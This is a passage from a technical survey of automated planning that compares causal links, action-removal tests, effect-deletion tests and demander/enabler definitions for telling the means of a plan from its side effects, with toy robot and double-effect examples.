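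The causal links do not determine whether the robot served the coffee or the water in order to serve a drink. The backward walk returns only one link because it stops at the nearest producer, which is serving the water if the robot serves the coffee first, and serving the coffee if it serves the water first. Lindner and Olz point out that choosing the first or the last producer does not help in general, since a planner has no reason to prefer either order. Most people would say the coffee was the drink and the water came with it. Lindner and Olz think a robot would need to know about that custom to say the same, and the planning task does not include it.

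A planner that records links during its search may have inserted the coffee step for the drink and added the water later. Like any search log, that record shows how the program found the plan, but it doesn't establish what each step does in the plan.

This uncertainty does not always affect which facts are means. In the lamp and candle plan, room-lit is a means to object-visible whichever source supplies it to LOOK. But the uncertainty can affect whether earlier facts are means. Suppose that lighting the candle requires matches, which an action FETCH supplies, and that the candle also decorates the table. The goal is for the object to be visible and the table decorated. After FETCH, the robot can run SWITCH, CANDLE, LOOK or CANDLE, SWITCH, LOOK. In the first plan, the backward walk stops at the candle, so having the matches is a means to seeing the object. In the second, it stops at the lamp,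 so having the matches is a means only to the decoration. Whether having the matches is a means to seeing the object therefore depends on the order of two steps that don't depend on each other, which was the complaint against the 2017 definition.

Keeping every link that satisfies the definition, not just the nearest, removes this dependence. The lamp and the candle then both have links to LOOK in either order, and the matches are a means to both ends. NONLIN's goal structure already allowed this, since an entry could list several contributors to one condition. The drawback is that the definition now counts the matches as a means to seeing even though the lamp would have been enough. For a moral checker this is the better error, because if getting the matches involved a harm, switching on the lamp last would not hide the harm's role as a means to seeing.

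A causal link also doesn't show that the consumer needed the producer. If the door had been open from the start and the robot ran OPEN anyway, OPEN would still have a link to CARRY, even though the parcel would have got in without OPEN. Determining whether the plan needed a step requires a removal test, which compares the plan with a version that lacks the step or its effect.

### From links to sentences

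Explanation systems treat causal links as reasons for actions. In what Lindner and Olz call the standard approach, a program turns each link into an "in order to" sentence. From the delivery plan it would generate "The robot unlocks the door in order to achieve that the door is unlocked, which enables opening it" and "The robot opens the door in order to achieve that the door is open, which enables carrying the parcel in". It would never generate a sentence in which the robot opens the door in order to make a noise, because no link has the noise as its condition.

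The systems that Lindner and Olz review differ mostly in what they do with the links. The robot of Stulp and colleagues names its current action when someone asks what it is doing, and follows the chain of links to later actions when someone asks why. PlanVerb, by Canal and colleagues, describes whole plans in natural language and can skip intermediate steps, for example by writing that the robot unlocks the door in order to bring in the parcel. Collins and colleagues turn the links into a structure of arguments that a user can query about any action. Seegebarth and colleagues generate explanations for hierarchical plans, in which large tasks break down into smaller ones.

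The link (A, e, B) records that A produced e and that B required it. A sentence with "in order to" also attributes a purpose to the robot, which the plan doesn't determine in the coffee and water example. The program could generate "The robot serves coffee in order to serve a drink", the same sentence about water, or both, with equal support from the plan. For such cases, Lindner and Olz suggest saying neutrally that serving coffee and serving water both result in a drink having been served. This is true in either order, but they suspect that a robot that talks this way about its own actions will seem less like a competent agent with intentions.

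## Removal tests: would the end come about without it?

To find out whether a plan needed one of its steps or effects, we have to remove something from the plan, run the rest and check whether the end still comes about. Published tests remove whole actions, the objects that an effect involves, or single effects. Only removing single effects reliably distinguishes the open door from the noise.

### Removing actions

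Planners often return plans with useless steps, and a stored plan may contain steps that are unnecessary for a new goal. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) defines several grades of *justified* step for cleaning up such plans. In the table, n is the number of actions in the plan, P is the total number of their preconditions and E is the total number of their effects. The time bounds also apply to plans that leave some steps unordered.

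| Grade | Condition | Time to find a version of this grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backward justified | The action supplies a fact to the goal or to another backward justified action | proportional to E·n² |
| Well-justified | The plan fails if one removes this action alone | proportional to P·n⁴ |
| Greedily justified | The goal fails if one removes this action and then every action that becomes inapplicable | proportional to P·n⁵ |
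| Perfectly justified | The plan fails whichever group of actions one removes | NP-hard |

Backward justification amounts to a chain of causal links from the action to the goal. Fink and Yang note that the triangle table relies on it too. Like a causal link, backward justification does not show that the plan needed the action. In their example, someone has a kettle of hot water and an empty cup and wants a cup of hot water. The plan is to pour the water into the cup and put the cup in a microwave. Microwaving is the last step that makes the water hot, so it is backward justified, even though the water was already hot.

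Well-justification excludes the microwave, because the plan works without it. If the water in the kettle is cold, the plan might be to boil it, pour it into the cup and put the cup in the microwave. This plan isn't well-justified either, because one can drop either the boiling or the microwaving, but not both. That leaves two well-justified versions of the plan, and the test doesn't determine which is better.

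A plan can pass this test at every step and still contain a useless group of steps. Fink and Yang give the example of a plan to fill a cup, empty it, fill it again and put it in the microwave. The second filling is impossible without the emptying, because the cup is already full, and if only the second filling is removed, the cup goes into the microwave empty. But the plan still works if both steps are removed together, so it is not perfectly justified.

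Greedy justification finds this particular group. It removes the emptying, then removes the second filling because it has become inapplicable, and the remaining plan still works. It also identifies some useless steps that count as well-justified. Suppose the delivery plan has two extra steps: RING, which adds bell-rung, and LISTEN, which requires bell-rung and adds nothing that the goal or another step requires. RING contributes nothing to the delivery, but it is well-justified because without it LISTEN is inapplicable and the sequence is no longer a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that, in general, a well-justified action need not start a chain of links that reaches the goal. The greedy test removes LISTEN along with RING and shows that the goal still holds.

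Fink and Yang call the result of the greedy method almost perfect. This example, which is not theirs, shows what it can miss. A lamp and a radio both have working batteries, and the goal is for both to work. TAKE removes the lamp's battery, so it deletes lamp-works and adds battery-in-hand. MOVE puts the radio's battery in the lamp, so it adds lamp-works and deletes radio-works. INSERT requires battery-in-hand and adds radio-works. TAKE and MOVE have no preconditions. The plan TAKE, MOVE, INSERT swaps the batteries. Without TAKE, INSERT drops out too and the radio has no battery. Without MOVE, the lamp doesn't work, and without INSERT, the radio doesn't. Every step is therefore greedily justified, even though the goal was already met before the plan began.

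Finding such groups is hard in general. Fink and Yang state that when the steps are in a fixed order, finding a greedily justified version of a plan takes time proportional to (P + E)·n², but finding a perfectly justified version is still NP-hard. Later researchers have mostly improved the fast methods. According to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), Nakhost and Müller reinvented greedy justification in 2010 under the name Action Elimination, and others have since added searches for actions that reverse each other and for cycles of actions that achieve nothing.

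The difficulty also arises in explaining plans. When a user suggests an action, the method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) changes the planning task so that, in every solution, some goal fact can be traced back to that action. The action may still belong to a group of actions that could be removed and the plan would still reach its goal. The paper concludes that ruling this out would probably require an extended search through such groups.

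The delivery plan UNLOCK, OPEN, CARRY, DIM meets even the strictest standard. Only DIM turns off the lights, only CARRY brings in the parcel, CARRY depends on OPEN, and OPEN depends on UNLOCK, so no group of steps can be removed without making the plan fail. But removing an action can show only that it was useful, not which of its effects made it useful, so the test does not show that the noise was a means. Removing OPEN removes both door-open and noise, and the parcel stays outside because the door is closed. If every effect of a needed action counted as a means, the noise would count, and so would the civilian deaths in the tactical bombing, since that plan needs BOMB.

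### Actions in a policy

Removing an action is harder to define when actions have uncertain outcomes. The solution is then usually a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state instead of fixing a sequence. Deleting the policy's action for a state leaves the agent there forever, so every action would seem necessary. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore apply the removal test to the possible runs of the policy. An action is required in a state if every run from that state to the goal has an action sequence that becomes invalid without that step. When outcomes are certain, there is only one such run, and the definition agrees with well-justification.

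In their example, a planner tells its user to order a dozen donuts before driving to the office. The baker may supply maple-glazed donuts, or strawberry ones with a coupon for a milkshake, and the route depends on which. Either way, the donuts help the user bribe a security guard for a parking spot, and from there the user reaches the office. The order is required because it contributes to every successful run, even though it looks pointless.

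To test this automatically, Sreedharan and colleagues build a new planning task with two copies of every fact. The first copy tracks the state that the policy uses to choose actions, so its choices stay the same. The second copy determines whether each action's preconditions hold. The action under test changes only the first copy. In the example, the policy proceeds as if the donuts had arrived, but the bribe is impossible because the second copy contains no donuts. If the task has no solution, the action was required.

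They applied the method to policies from an existing planner, PRP, in five standard domains. The share of required actions ranged from 75.25% in Exploding Blocksworld to 100% in Triangle Tireworld. In four of the domains the test took between 1.3 and 2.4 seconds on average. In Triangle Tireworld it averaged about 81 seconds, mainly because of a few very large problems, the largest of which had nearly 400,000 facts.

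Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. An action that matters in most runs but not all does not count as required, and a policy can reach its goal even if none of its actions is required. They leave weaker notions, such as being needed in at least one run, for later work.

### Removing the objects

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logical operator, which they used in their trolley simulations, removes objects. An effect e1 is a mere side effect with respect to e2 if e2 still comes about after the operator removes the objects involved in e1. Otherwise e1 is a means to e2.

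The operator works on a set of formulas Γ, which describes the situation and the laws that govern it. The expression ⊙(f) gives the objects that an effect f mentions. For "Jack is hungry" this is Jack, and for "Jack is married to Mary's sister" it is Jack, Mary and Mary's sister. The expression ⊗(Γ, θ) gives the formulas in Γ that mention none of the objects in θ. To test whether f is a means to a later fact g, the program drops every formula that mentions an object in f and checks whether the remaining formulas imply that g does not hold.

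The printed formula does not quite match this description. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's preprint, the set that remains after the removal is

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f))

But ⊗ has already dropped the formulas that mention the objects, so subtracting its result from Γ leaves exactly those formulas. If Γ has ten formulas and three of them mention the objects, ⊗ keeps seven, and the subtraction leaves the three that should have been removed. The conference proceedings version of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defines ⊗ in the same words and appears to have the same formula. The intended expression is evidently ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) alone, because the accompanying prose describes removing the formulas that mention the objects.

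The formula has another slip. It requires only that *if* f and g both hold, g fails after the removal. If either never holds, the condition is automatically true, and f counts as a means to g. Requiring both to hold would fix this. The slip doesn't affect their test for double effect, because that test considers only harms and benefits that do hold.

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of the operator, e1 is throwing a stone at a window and e2 is the window breaking. Without the stone the window wouldn't break, so e1 is a means to e2. They admit that the definition becomes less intuitive when both effects involve the same object. If e1 is hitting the window with a bat, the test removes the window along with the bat, so there is no window left to break. They describe the definition as far from perfect but good enough for a first version.

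The stone example has the same problem, although they don't mention it. Throwing a stone *at a window* involves the window, so the operator removes both. This gives the right answer, but it would do the same for effects that have nothing to do with the breaking. If someone cleaned the window before the stone hit it, the window's being clean would count as a means to its being broken.

This makes the operator unreliable on the delivery plan, because the result depends on how the modeller phrases the noise. If the two effects of OPEN are "the door is open" and "the door has made a noise", both mention the door. The operator then drops every formula about the door, and nothing connects carrying the parcel with getting it into the laboratory. The delivery fails, so the noise counts as a means to it. If the modeller instead writes "there has been a noise in the corridor", the operator removes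 the corridor. The delivery still succeeds, provided its description does not mention the corridor, and the noise counts as a side effect. In a plain STRIPS task, where facts are whole statements without internal structure, the operator has no objects to remove.

Removing a person from the scene has some appeal as a moral test. If no civilians lived nearby, the tactical bomber would still destroy the factory, but the terror bomber would achieve nothing. The test can give the wrong answer, though, when a person is involved in the plan in more than one way. Suppose a robot's beeping annoys a porter, who then unlocks the gate as part of his ordinary duties. Without the porter the gate would stay locked, so by this test his annoyance is a means to getting through, even though he would have unlocked the gate in any mood.

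### Removing single effects

Lindner and colleagues keep the objects and actions and remove only the effect being tested. Let g be an end that holds in the final state of a plan. In the terms used here, a fact e is a means to g if the plan contains some set of actions such that, when we remove e from their effects and rerun the plan, g no longer holds in the final state.

The rerun needs a special rule, because a plan without one of its effects often breaks down partway. If an action is no longer applicable, the rerun skips it, leaves the state as it was and goes on to the next action. Striking each addition in the delivery plan in turn gives these results, worked out here:

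| Fact struck | Actions skipped | Ends that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| door-unlocked | OPEN, CARRY | parcel-in-lab |
| door-open | CARRY | parcel-in-lab |
| noise | none | none |
| parcel-in-lab | none | parcel-in-lab |
| lights-off | none | lights-off |

The open door is a means to the delivery but not to turning off the lights, and the noise is a means to nothing. The position of DIM makes no difference. Without the skipping rule, striking door-open would make the whole sequence invalid at CARRY, so both ends would fail and the open door would again count as a means to turning off the lights. For the same reason, the rule gives the right answers for the tea-serving robot, which skips Bob if he doesn't want tea and still serves Alice.

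The rerun keeps the sequence of actions fixed because its purpose is to identify what this plan relied on, not to predict what a real robot would do. A robot that monitors its plan, as PLANEX did, would try the door again if it stayed shut, but its ability to recover from a failure doesn't change what the plan relied on.

The test also resolves two cases that causal links did not. If the door was open from the start, striking door-open from the effects of OPEN changes nothing, so the plan did not use that effect. In the other example, the robot fetches matches to light a candle, but an electric lamp also lights the room. Striking has-matches prevents the robot from lighting the candle but does not affect the lamp. Having the matches is therefore a means to the decorated table but not to seeing the object, whichever light comes on first. Unlike the test, a causal link identifies which action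 supplied a fact and which one used it.

Removing an effect and removing the whole action can give opposite answers. Lindner and colleagues construct a case with three facts, p, h and g, all false at the start, where h is a harm and g is the goal. The plan has a single action, which makes p and h true. An event then makes g true if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true regardless. Without the action, p and h are both false when the event occurs, so g still comes about, and so does the harm. Removing only h from the action's effects leaves p true and h false, so g fails. The harm is therefore a means to the goal even though the goal does not depend on the action that produced the harm. The example is artificial, but it shows that a harm can count as a means even when the agent could not have prevented it by doing nothing.

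### Which occurrences to strike

The definition refers to "some set of actions" because several actions may produce the same fact. In their 2018 workshop paper, Lindner and colleagues first considered striking the effect from just one action. This gives the wrong answer in the lamp and candle example. Striking room-lit from only one source leaves the object visible, so the light would not count as a means to seeing it unless one strikes room-lit from both.

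Striking every occurrence fails in other cases. Lindner and colleagues describe a light switch. Pressing it makes pressed true, and an event then toggles the light and resets pressed. Suppose the light starts off, the robot presses the switch twice, and the goal is for the light to be off. If one strikes pressed from both actions, the light never changes, so the goal still holds, but if one strikes it from only one of them, the light ends up on.

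| Struck from | Lamp and candle: object visible? | Two presses: light off? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither action | yes | yes |
| first only | yes | no |
| second only | yes | no |
| both | no | yes |

The two presses together leave the light as it was, so the plan is not perfectly justified, and one could object that perhaps nothing in it deserves to be called a means. A small change to the example, not made in either version of the paper, avoids this objection. Suppose the robot presses the switch, reads a book, which requires the light to be on, and presses the switch again. The goal is for the book to be read and the light to be off, so the plan needs all three steps. If we remove the effect pressed from both presses, the robot skips the reading and the light is still off at the end. If we remove it from the second press alone, the light stays on. So pressing the switch is a means to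 the light's being off at the end, and we find this out only by removing the effect from some presses and not others.

If k actions in a plan produce the fact, each of their 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets may need its own rerun. That is 1 rerun for one action, 3 for two, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. The empty set needs no rerun because removing it leaves the plan unchanged.

Some plans don't require this search. The delivery plan produces each fact only once, so five reruns cover all its additions. A shortcut not stated in the paper applies to tasks with only positive preconditions, no deletions, no conditional effects and no events. In such a task, striking more occurrences never adds facts to later states, and an action that was inapplicable stays inapplicable. So if striking some set of occurrences blocks the end, striking all of them does too, and one rerun is enough.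 This argument fails when actions can delete facts, because skipping an action may leave in place a fact it would have removed.

To test whether one subgoal depends on another, Sreedharan and colleagues remove a fact from the additions of every action. Their setting allows deletions but excludes conditional effects and negative preconditions. Because a run ends when a precondition fails, rather than skipping the action and continuing, removing the fact from every action's additions is the strictest test in this setting.

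### The cost of checking for harm

Lindner and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-complete, in the general case, to decide whether a plan is free of instrumental harm, meaning that no harm in its final state is a means to an end. To show that a plan fails this check, it is enough to name a harm, an end and a set of actions, then rerun the plan once to confirm that removing the harm from those actions' effects blocks the end. Showing that a plan passes requires ruling out every set of actions.

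The hardness proof starts from 3SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause lists three variable settings and is satisfied by any one of them. For a related theorem about avoidable harm, Lindner and colleagues build a plan with one action per variable, which makes that variable true. Leaving the action out keeps the variable false, so each choice of actions to leave out corresponds to one assignment of the variables. The plan's harm is avoidable exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. For instrumental harm, they sketch the same construction, but instead of omitting actions they strike effects that would otherwise trigger events that set the variables.

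This worst-case result has little bearing on plans in which each harm occurs once or twice, which may be the most common plans in practice. A checker could also count how many actions produce each harmful fact and warn the user when the number is too large for a complete search.

### Ends that are means to themselves

In the last two rows of the delivery table, the definition oddly counts parcel-in-lab and lights-off each as a means to itself. Parcel-in-lab qualifies because, if we remove it from CARRY, the parcel does not end up in the laboratory. Lights-off qualifies for the same reason.

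This holds for every end that is false at the start and that only the plan's actions make true. If we remove the end from the effects of every action that produces it, no action makes it true, so it is still false in the final state. The definition is therefore satisfied with e and g as the same fact. Lindner and colleagues do not mention this consequence.

If e and g can be the same fact, the definition counts a goal as a means to itself. This makes little difference to a checker for double effect. If a goal fact is itself a harm, the checker rejects the plan for using a harm as a means, but the doctrine would rule out the plan anyway because it forbids harmful ends. The problem matters more for explanation, because a program that turned the definition into sentences could write that the robot brought the parcel into the laboratory in order for the parcel to be in the laboratory. Requiring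 e and g to be different facts removes the problem.

### Two routes to the same end

A more serious problem arises when two different facts each lead to the end, because the test can remove one fact from many actions but never two different facts at once. The following example, again not from the paper, extends the terror bomber plan.

| Action | Preconditions | Additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BOMB | none | civilians-dead |
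| BLOCKADE | none | civilians-starving |
| ACCEPT-SURRENDER | civilians-dead | war-over |
| SIGN-TREATY | civilians-starving | war-over |

The plan consists of all four actions in this order, and the goal is war-over. If one removes civilians-dead, the robot skips ACCEPT-SURRENDER, but SIGN-TREATY still ends the war. If one removes civilians-starving, ACCEPT-SURRENDER still ends it. Under this definition, neither harm is a means to ending the war, so a checker that uses it finds no instrumental harm. The checker would reject a plan with only the bombing or only the blockade, but it accepts this plan, which has both.

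How the modeller names the facts affects this too. The lamp and the candle count as means because both produce the same fact, room-lit. If the model had separate facts for lamplight and candlelight, with a separate looking action for each, neither light would be a means to seeing the object.

Requiring the plan to be perfectly justified rules out the four-step plan in the bombing example, because that plan still ends the war without BLOCKADE and SIGN-TREATY. The planner has to submit a plan with only one route, and the removal test then detects any harm that this route uses. If one of the routes is harmless, such as a negotiation, the planner can keep that one.

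For plain STRIPS with positive preconditions and no conditional effects or events, this works in general. Take a perfectly justified plan and strike a fact e so that at least one action becomes inapplicable. Suppose every end still comes about. Then the actions that the rerun did not skip reached the goal without the struck occurrences of e. They would also reach it with those occurrences restored, because an additional true fact cannot make a positive precondition or a goal fact fail. The skipped actions could therefore have been removed from the original plan, which contradicts the assumption that it was perfectly justified. So at least one end must fail, and e is a means to it.

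The guarantee covers only whether e is a means to *some* end. Suppose ACCEPT-SURRENDER also frees the prisoners, SIGN-TREATY also opens the port, and the goal is to end the war, free the prisoners and open the port. The plan now needs all four actions. Removing the effect civilians-dead leaves the prisoners captive, so the deaths are a means to freeing them, but they still don't count as a means to ending the war. A moral checker would reject the plan, while an explanation of how the war ended would omit the deaths.

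Perfect justification is hard to check, but a planner that always finds the shortest plan guarantees it, because if the plan still worked without some group of steps, it would not be the shortest. The requirement rules out deliberate backups. These are useless in a STRIPS task, where every action works as described, but a robot in the real world may have good reason to include them.

The loophole reappears once events can bring about the end, as in Lindner and colleagues' formalism. Suppose BOMB also destroys a factory, BLOCKADE also closes a port, and both results are among the goals. Replace the surrender and the treaty with two events, one that ends the war if civilians have died and another that ends it if they are starving. The plan is now just BOMB and BLOCKADE. It is perfectly justified, because it needs both actions for the factory and the port, and events cannot be removed from a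 plan. Yet if either harm is struck, the other still ends the war, so neither counts as a means to anything. To catch this case, the test would have to strike sets of different facts together, which adds many more combinations to a check that is already co-NP-complete.

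## Deletions, repairs and prevented harms

The means discussed so far were nearly all facts that an action had made true. Plans also rely on facts being false, and sometimes they delete a fact that the goal requires and restore it later. Lindner and Olz give an example of such a plan, in which causal links lead to an absurd explanation. A robot has to serve a coke from the fridge, and there must still be coke in the fridge afterwards. The fridge holds only one coke at a time.

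| Action | Preconditions | Additions | Deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERVE | coke-in-fridge | coke-served | coke-in-fridge |
| REFILL | coke-in-fridge is false | coke-in-fridge | none |

Suppose coke-in-fridge is true at the start, the goal is coke-served and coke-in-fridge, and the plan is SERVE, REFILL. REFILL needs an empty fridge and SERVE empties it, so there is a causal link from SERVE to REFILL, and another from REFILL to the goal. A program that turns causal links into "in order to" sentences would wrongly output that the robot serves coke in order to refill the fridge, in order to have coke in the fridge. The chain definition of a means is wrong in the same way, because under it the empty fridge is a means to having coke there.

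SERVE also has a link that carries coke-served to the goal. Lindner and Olz show that telling the program to prefer links that lead straight to the goal does not work in general. If the goal is instead for the robot to be paid, and a further action GET-PAID requires coke-served, neither link from SERVE leads straight to the goal.

### Why links do not add up

Programs that explain plans often treat causal links as transitive. From (A, x, B) and (B, y, C) they infer (A, y, C), so they can leave out the middle step. Lindner and Olz give an example where this is harmless. Someone turns on a coffee machine so that it works, presses the button, and gets coffee, so it is fair to say that they turned on the machine to get coffee. But for the coke robot, the same inference implies that serving coke achieves there being coke in the fridge.

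A removal test separates the two cases. If nobody turns on the machine, there is no coffee. If the robot does not serve the coke, it cannot refill the fridge, but the old coke is still there. The final coke therefore does not depend on SERVE, even though it depends on REFILL in the actual plan and REFILL depends on SERVE.

Chains can also mislead when nothing needs repair. Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, discuss an engineer who flips a railway switch so that a train takes the left track instead of the right. The tracks join again further on, so the train arrives either way. Batusov and Soutchanski work backwards from the arrival, computing what had to be true before each action. At the first junction, this condition covers both positions of the switch, so it is always true. The search ends there, so flipping the switch does not count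 as a cause of the arrival.

Their method does not help with the coke robot, a case they do not discuss. The last action that made coke-in-fridge true is REFILL. REFILL required an empty fridge, and SERVE emptied it, so the method counts SERVE as a cause of there being coke in the fridge.

### Demanders and enablers

Lindner and Olz solve this by distinguishing effects that make a later action possible from effects that make it necessary. Let A be an action in the plan and e a fact that holds just before A.

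- e is a *demander* of A if the plan could have done without A had e not held. To check this, reverse e in the state just before A, leave everything else as it was, and see whether some of the actions after A, in their original order, reach the goal. All of them or none of them may be needed.
- e is an *enabler* of A if it is a precondition of A, and a *proper enabler* if it is a precondition but not a demander.

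The coke plan gives these results:

| Action | Fact before it | If the fact is reversed | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERVE | coke-in-fridge | REFILL alone serves no coke | proper enabler |
| SERVE | coke-served is false | the goal already holds | demander |
| REFILL | coke-in-fridge is false | the goal already holds | demander |
| REFILL | coke-served | the goal fails | neither |

The empty fridge makes refilling both possible and necessary, so it is an enabler but not a proper one. Lindner and Olz then replace causal links with two kinds of link. An *E-link* connects the producer of a fact to an action the fact properly enables, and a *D-link* connects the producer to an action the fact demands. Their program verbalizes E-links with "enables" and D-links with "requires". For the coke robot, it writes that serving the coke leaves the fridge without one and so requires a refill.

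This suggests correcting the chain definition so that a chain from a means to an end may contain only E-links, though Lindner and Olz do not propose this. The empty fridge is then no longer a means. The results for the delivery plan stay the same, because every causal link in it is an E-link.

The absence of a fact can be a proper enabler of one action and a demander of another. Suppose a robot sedates a guard, carries a parcel past him and wakes him. CARRY and WAKE both require guard-awake to be false, and the goal is parcel-inside and guard-awake. If the guard had been awake before CARRY, the parcel would have stayed outside, so his being asleep is a proper enabler of CARRY. If he had been awake before WAKE, the goal would already have held, so his being asleep is a demander of WAKE. The corrected definition therefore makes his sleep a means to getting the parcel inside, but not to his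 being awake at the end.

A demander need not be a precondition. In another of Lindner and Olz's examples, a robot reaches its destination by passing too close to a person, which adds the fact violation. It then apologizes, which deletes violation. Apologizing has no preconditions, since a robot can say sorry at any time, so no causal link connects the two actions. An explanation based on links therefore cannot include the sentence "The robot says sorry because it passed by closely". But the apology would have been unnecessary without the violation, so violation is a demander of it. The chain definition correctly counts the violation as a side effect but does not capture the reason for the apology.

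The wording of the goal can change a fact's role. In Lindner and Olz's example, a robot carries a chair from the office to the hallway. The fact chair-in-office is a proper enabler if the goal is for the chair to be in the hallway, but a demander if the goal is for the chair to be out of the office. Lindner and Olz find this appealing because in the second case the chair's presence in the office is the problem to solve. However, if the goal includes both conditions, chair-in-office is a proper enabler again, because reversing it alone still leaves chair-in-hallway false.

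Reversing one fact at a time also misses repairs that have two reasons. Suppose the robot mixes a drink from the only coke and the only juice in the fridge, and a single action, RESTOCK, requires both to be missing and replaces both. Had the coke still been there, RESTOCK would have been needed for the juice, and vice versa. So neither absence is a demander and both are proper enablers. The program would again write that mixing the drink *enables* restocking the fridge. This is the counterpart, for demanders, of the two-routes problem in the effect-deletion test.

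### The cost, and a robot at a laboratory door

Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a given selection of later actions to keep reaches the goal, but finding such a selection may require trying every possible one.

Their proof uses 3SAT again. For each logical variable, the plan contains one action that makes it true and one that makes it false. Each of these actions uses up a resource, but another action between them replaces it, so the actual plan can execute both. Reversing a fact at the start removes the plan's first action, and without that action, the resources cannot be replaced. Each variable can then take only one value, and the remaining actions reach the goal only if the chosen values satisfy every clause.

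Lindner and Olz also ran their method on a TIAGo, a mobile robot from PAL Robotics. The robot starts in an office and has to get into a laboratory, and the office must be protected from the laboratory's noise at the end. The robot can ask a person to open the door, move through it, and ask a person to close it. Opening the door removes the sound protection, and closing it restores it. The planner Fast Downward returned a plan with these three steps in this order, and the robot explained each step as it carried it out.

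As printed, the model's only precondition for moving is that the robot be in the office. Moving alone would then reach the goal, making the other two steps superfluous. The printed model evidently omits the precondition that the door be open. With that precondition restored, the open door is a proper enabler of moving, and the loss of sound protection is a demander of asking someone to close the door. The open door is not itself a demander of that request, because if the door alone had been shut, the office would still have been unprotected in the model.

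Computing all the links and sentences took 120 milliseconds, and the robot has to do it only once, after planning. This is fast enough for a conversation, but the plan was tiny. For its first action there are at most 4 selections of later actions to try, while for the first action of a thirty-step plan there are more than 500 million. Lindner and Olz expect the effort to grow exponentially with plan length and leave optimizations for later. They also leave open when a robot should give its explanations and how to word them.

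### How an absence becomes usable

In plain STRIPS with positive preconditions, a deletion can break a plan but can never be a means under a removal test. If the deletion is removed and the plan is rerun, every later state contains all the facts it had before, and possibly more, so no precondition or goal fact can fail.

Yet people often use absences, as the robot uses the fact that the guard is not awake. One way for a modeller to make an absence usable is to allow negative preconditions, as *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* does, so that REFILL can require coke-in-fridge to be false.

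Another option is to add a complementary fact, such as fridge-empty. Every action that deletes coke-in-fridge must then add fridge-empty, every action that adds coke-in-fridge must delete fridge-empty, and exactly one of the two must be true at the start. REFILL can then require fridge-empty, so all its preconditions are positive. In SAS+, the modeller can instead use a single variable, *fridge*, with the values *coke* and *empty*.

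A planner finds the same plan in all three encodings, and the chain definition gives the same wrong answer in each. In the encoding with fridge-empty, the wrong answer follows from additions alone, so forbidding negative preconditions does not correct the error.

### The same fridge in three encodings

The effect-deletion test, which deletes an effect and reruns the plan, gives different answers depending on the encoding. Neither paper by Lindner and his co-authors includes the following comparison. In each row, the test deletes the effect of SERVE that represents the empty fridge.

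| Encoding | Effect struck | State after SERVE | Final state | Means to having coke in the fridge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One SAS+ variable | fridge becomes *empty* | coke served, fridge = *coke* | coke in fridge | no |
| One fact, negative precondition | deletion of coke-in-fridge | coke-served, coke-in-fridge | coke in fridge | no |
| Two facts, positive preconditions | addition of fridge-empty | coke-served | no coke in fridge | yes |

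The rerun skips REFILL in every row. This does no harm in the first two, because the old coke is still in the fridge. In the third, SERVE still deletes coke-in-fridge, because the test removed only the addition. The fridge then neither contains a coke nor is empty, so REFILL cannot be applied and there is no coke at the end.

The result of the demander test changes for the same reason. If one makes fridge-empty false before REFILL and leaves coke-in-fridge false, the goal fails, so fridge-empty is not a demander. Since it is a precondition, it becomes a proper enabler. The falsity of coke-in-fridge is still a demander, though no longer a precondition. Lindner and Olz's program would now write both that having no coke in the fridge requires refilling it and that the empty fridge enables refilling it, which are acceptable together. The chain of E-links is worse, because it again makes the empty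 fridge a means to having coke there.

### Striking linked effects together

An obvious remedy is to treat "fridge-empty becomes true" and "coke-in-fridge becomes false" as one change, and to strike or reverse them together. SERVE then leaves the coke where it was, the rerun skips REFILL, and the goal still holds. The demander verdict also returns to normal, and the two-fact encoding now behaves like the SAS+ variable.

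But applying the test requires knowing which effects to link, and the STRIPS task doesn't contain that information. Comparing the fridge with a made-up military task shows why. RAID requires peace, deletes it, and adds territory-held and hostages-held. EXCHANGE requires hostages-held, deletes it, and adds peace. Peace is true at the start, and the goal is territory-held and peace.

| Fridge task | Military task |
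| --- | --- |
| coke-in-fridge | peace |
| coke-served | territory-held |
| fridge-empty | hostages-held |
| SERVE | RAID |
| REFILL | EXCHANGE |

Replacing the names in the left column with those in the right turns the first task into the second. Most people would say that the raiders used the hostages as a means to restoring peace, but nobody would say that the robot used the empty fridge as a means to having coke. A definition based only on the order of the steps, the action descriptions and the goal must classify both cases the same way. Adding the requirement that removing the whole action must also block the end would exclude fridge-empty as a means, but it would also exclude the hostages, since without the raid there would have been peace all along.

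The two cases differ because an empty fridge is a fridge with no coke in it, whereas holding hostages is not the same as the absence of peace. A modeller who uses one SAS+ variable for the fridge, and separate variables for peace and the hostages, has included this difference in the model. This partly justifies letting the verdict depend on the encoding. But modellers usually choose an encoding for convenience, without thinking about means and ends.

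Automatic grouping is risky for the same reason. Programs that translate STRIPS into SAS+ look for facts that are never true together, since these can become values of one variable. In the military task, exactly one of peace and hostages-held is true in every reachable state. If a translator merged them, striking hostages-held would leave peace in place, and the hostages would no longer count as a means. The opposite error could occur in the laboratory door example. Exactly one of "the door is open" and "the office is sound-protected" is true in every reachable state, so a translator could merge these too. An open door and the loss of sound protection would then be the same value, and the noise would count as a means to entering the laboratory.

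Variables with more than two values cause a further difficulty for demanders. Suppose a fridge can hold coke, hold juice or be empty. Deleting the effect "becomes empty" leaves the previous value in place, so the effect-deletion test still has a definite result. Reversing "empty" has no definite result, because the fridge could then contain either drink. Lindner and Olz define demanders only for facts that are true or false.

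### Harms that the plan repairs

Repairs also affect moral checks. Lindner and colleagues propose a rule against instrumental harm that applies only to harms that hold in the final state. So even if sedating the guard to get the parcel inside is a harm, the rule permits the plan because he is awake again at the end.

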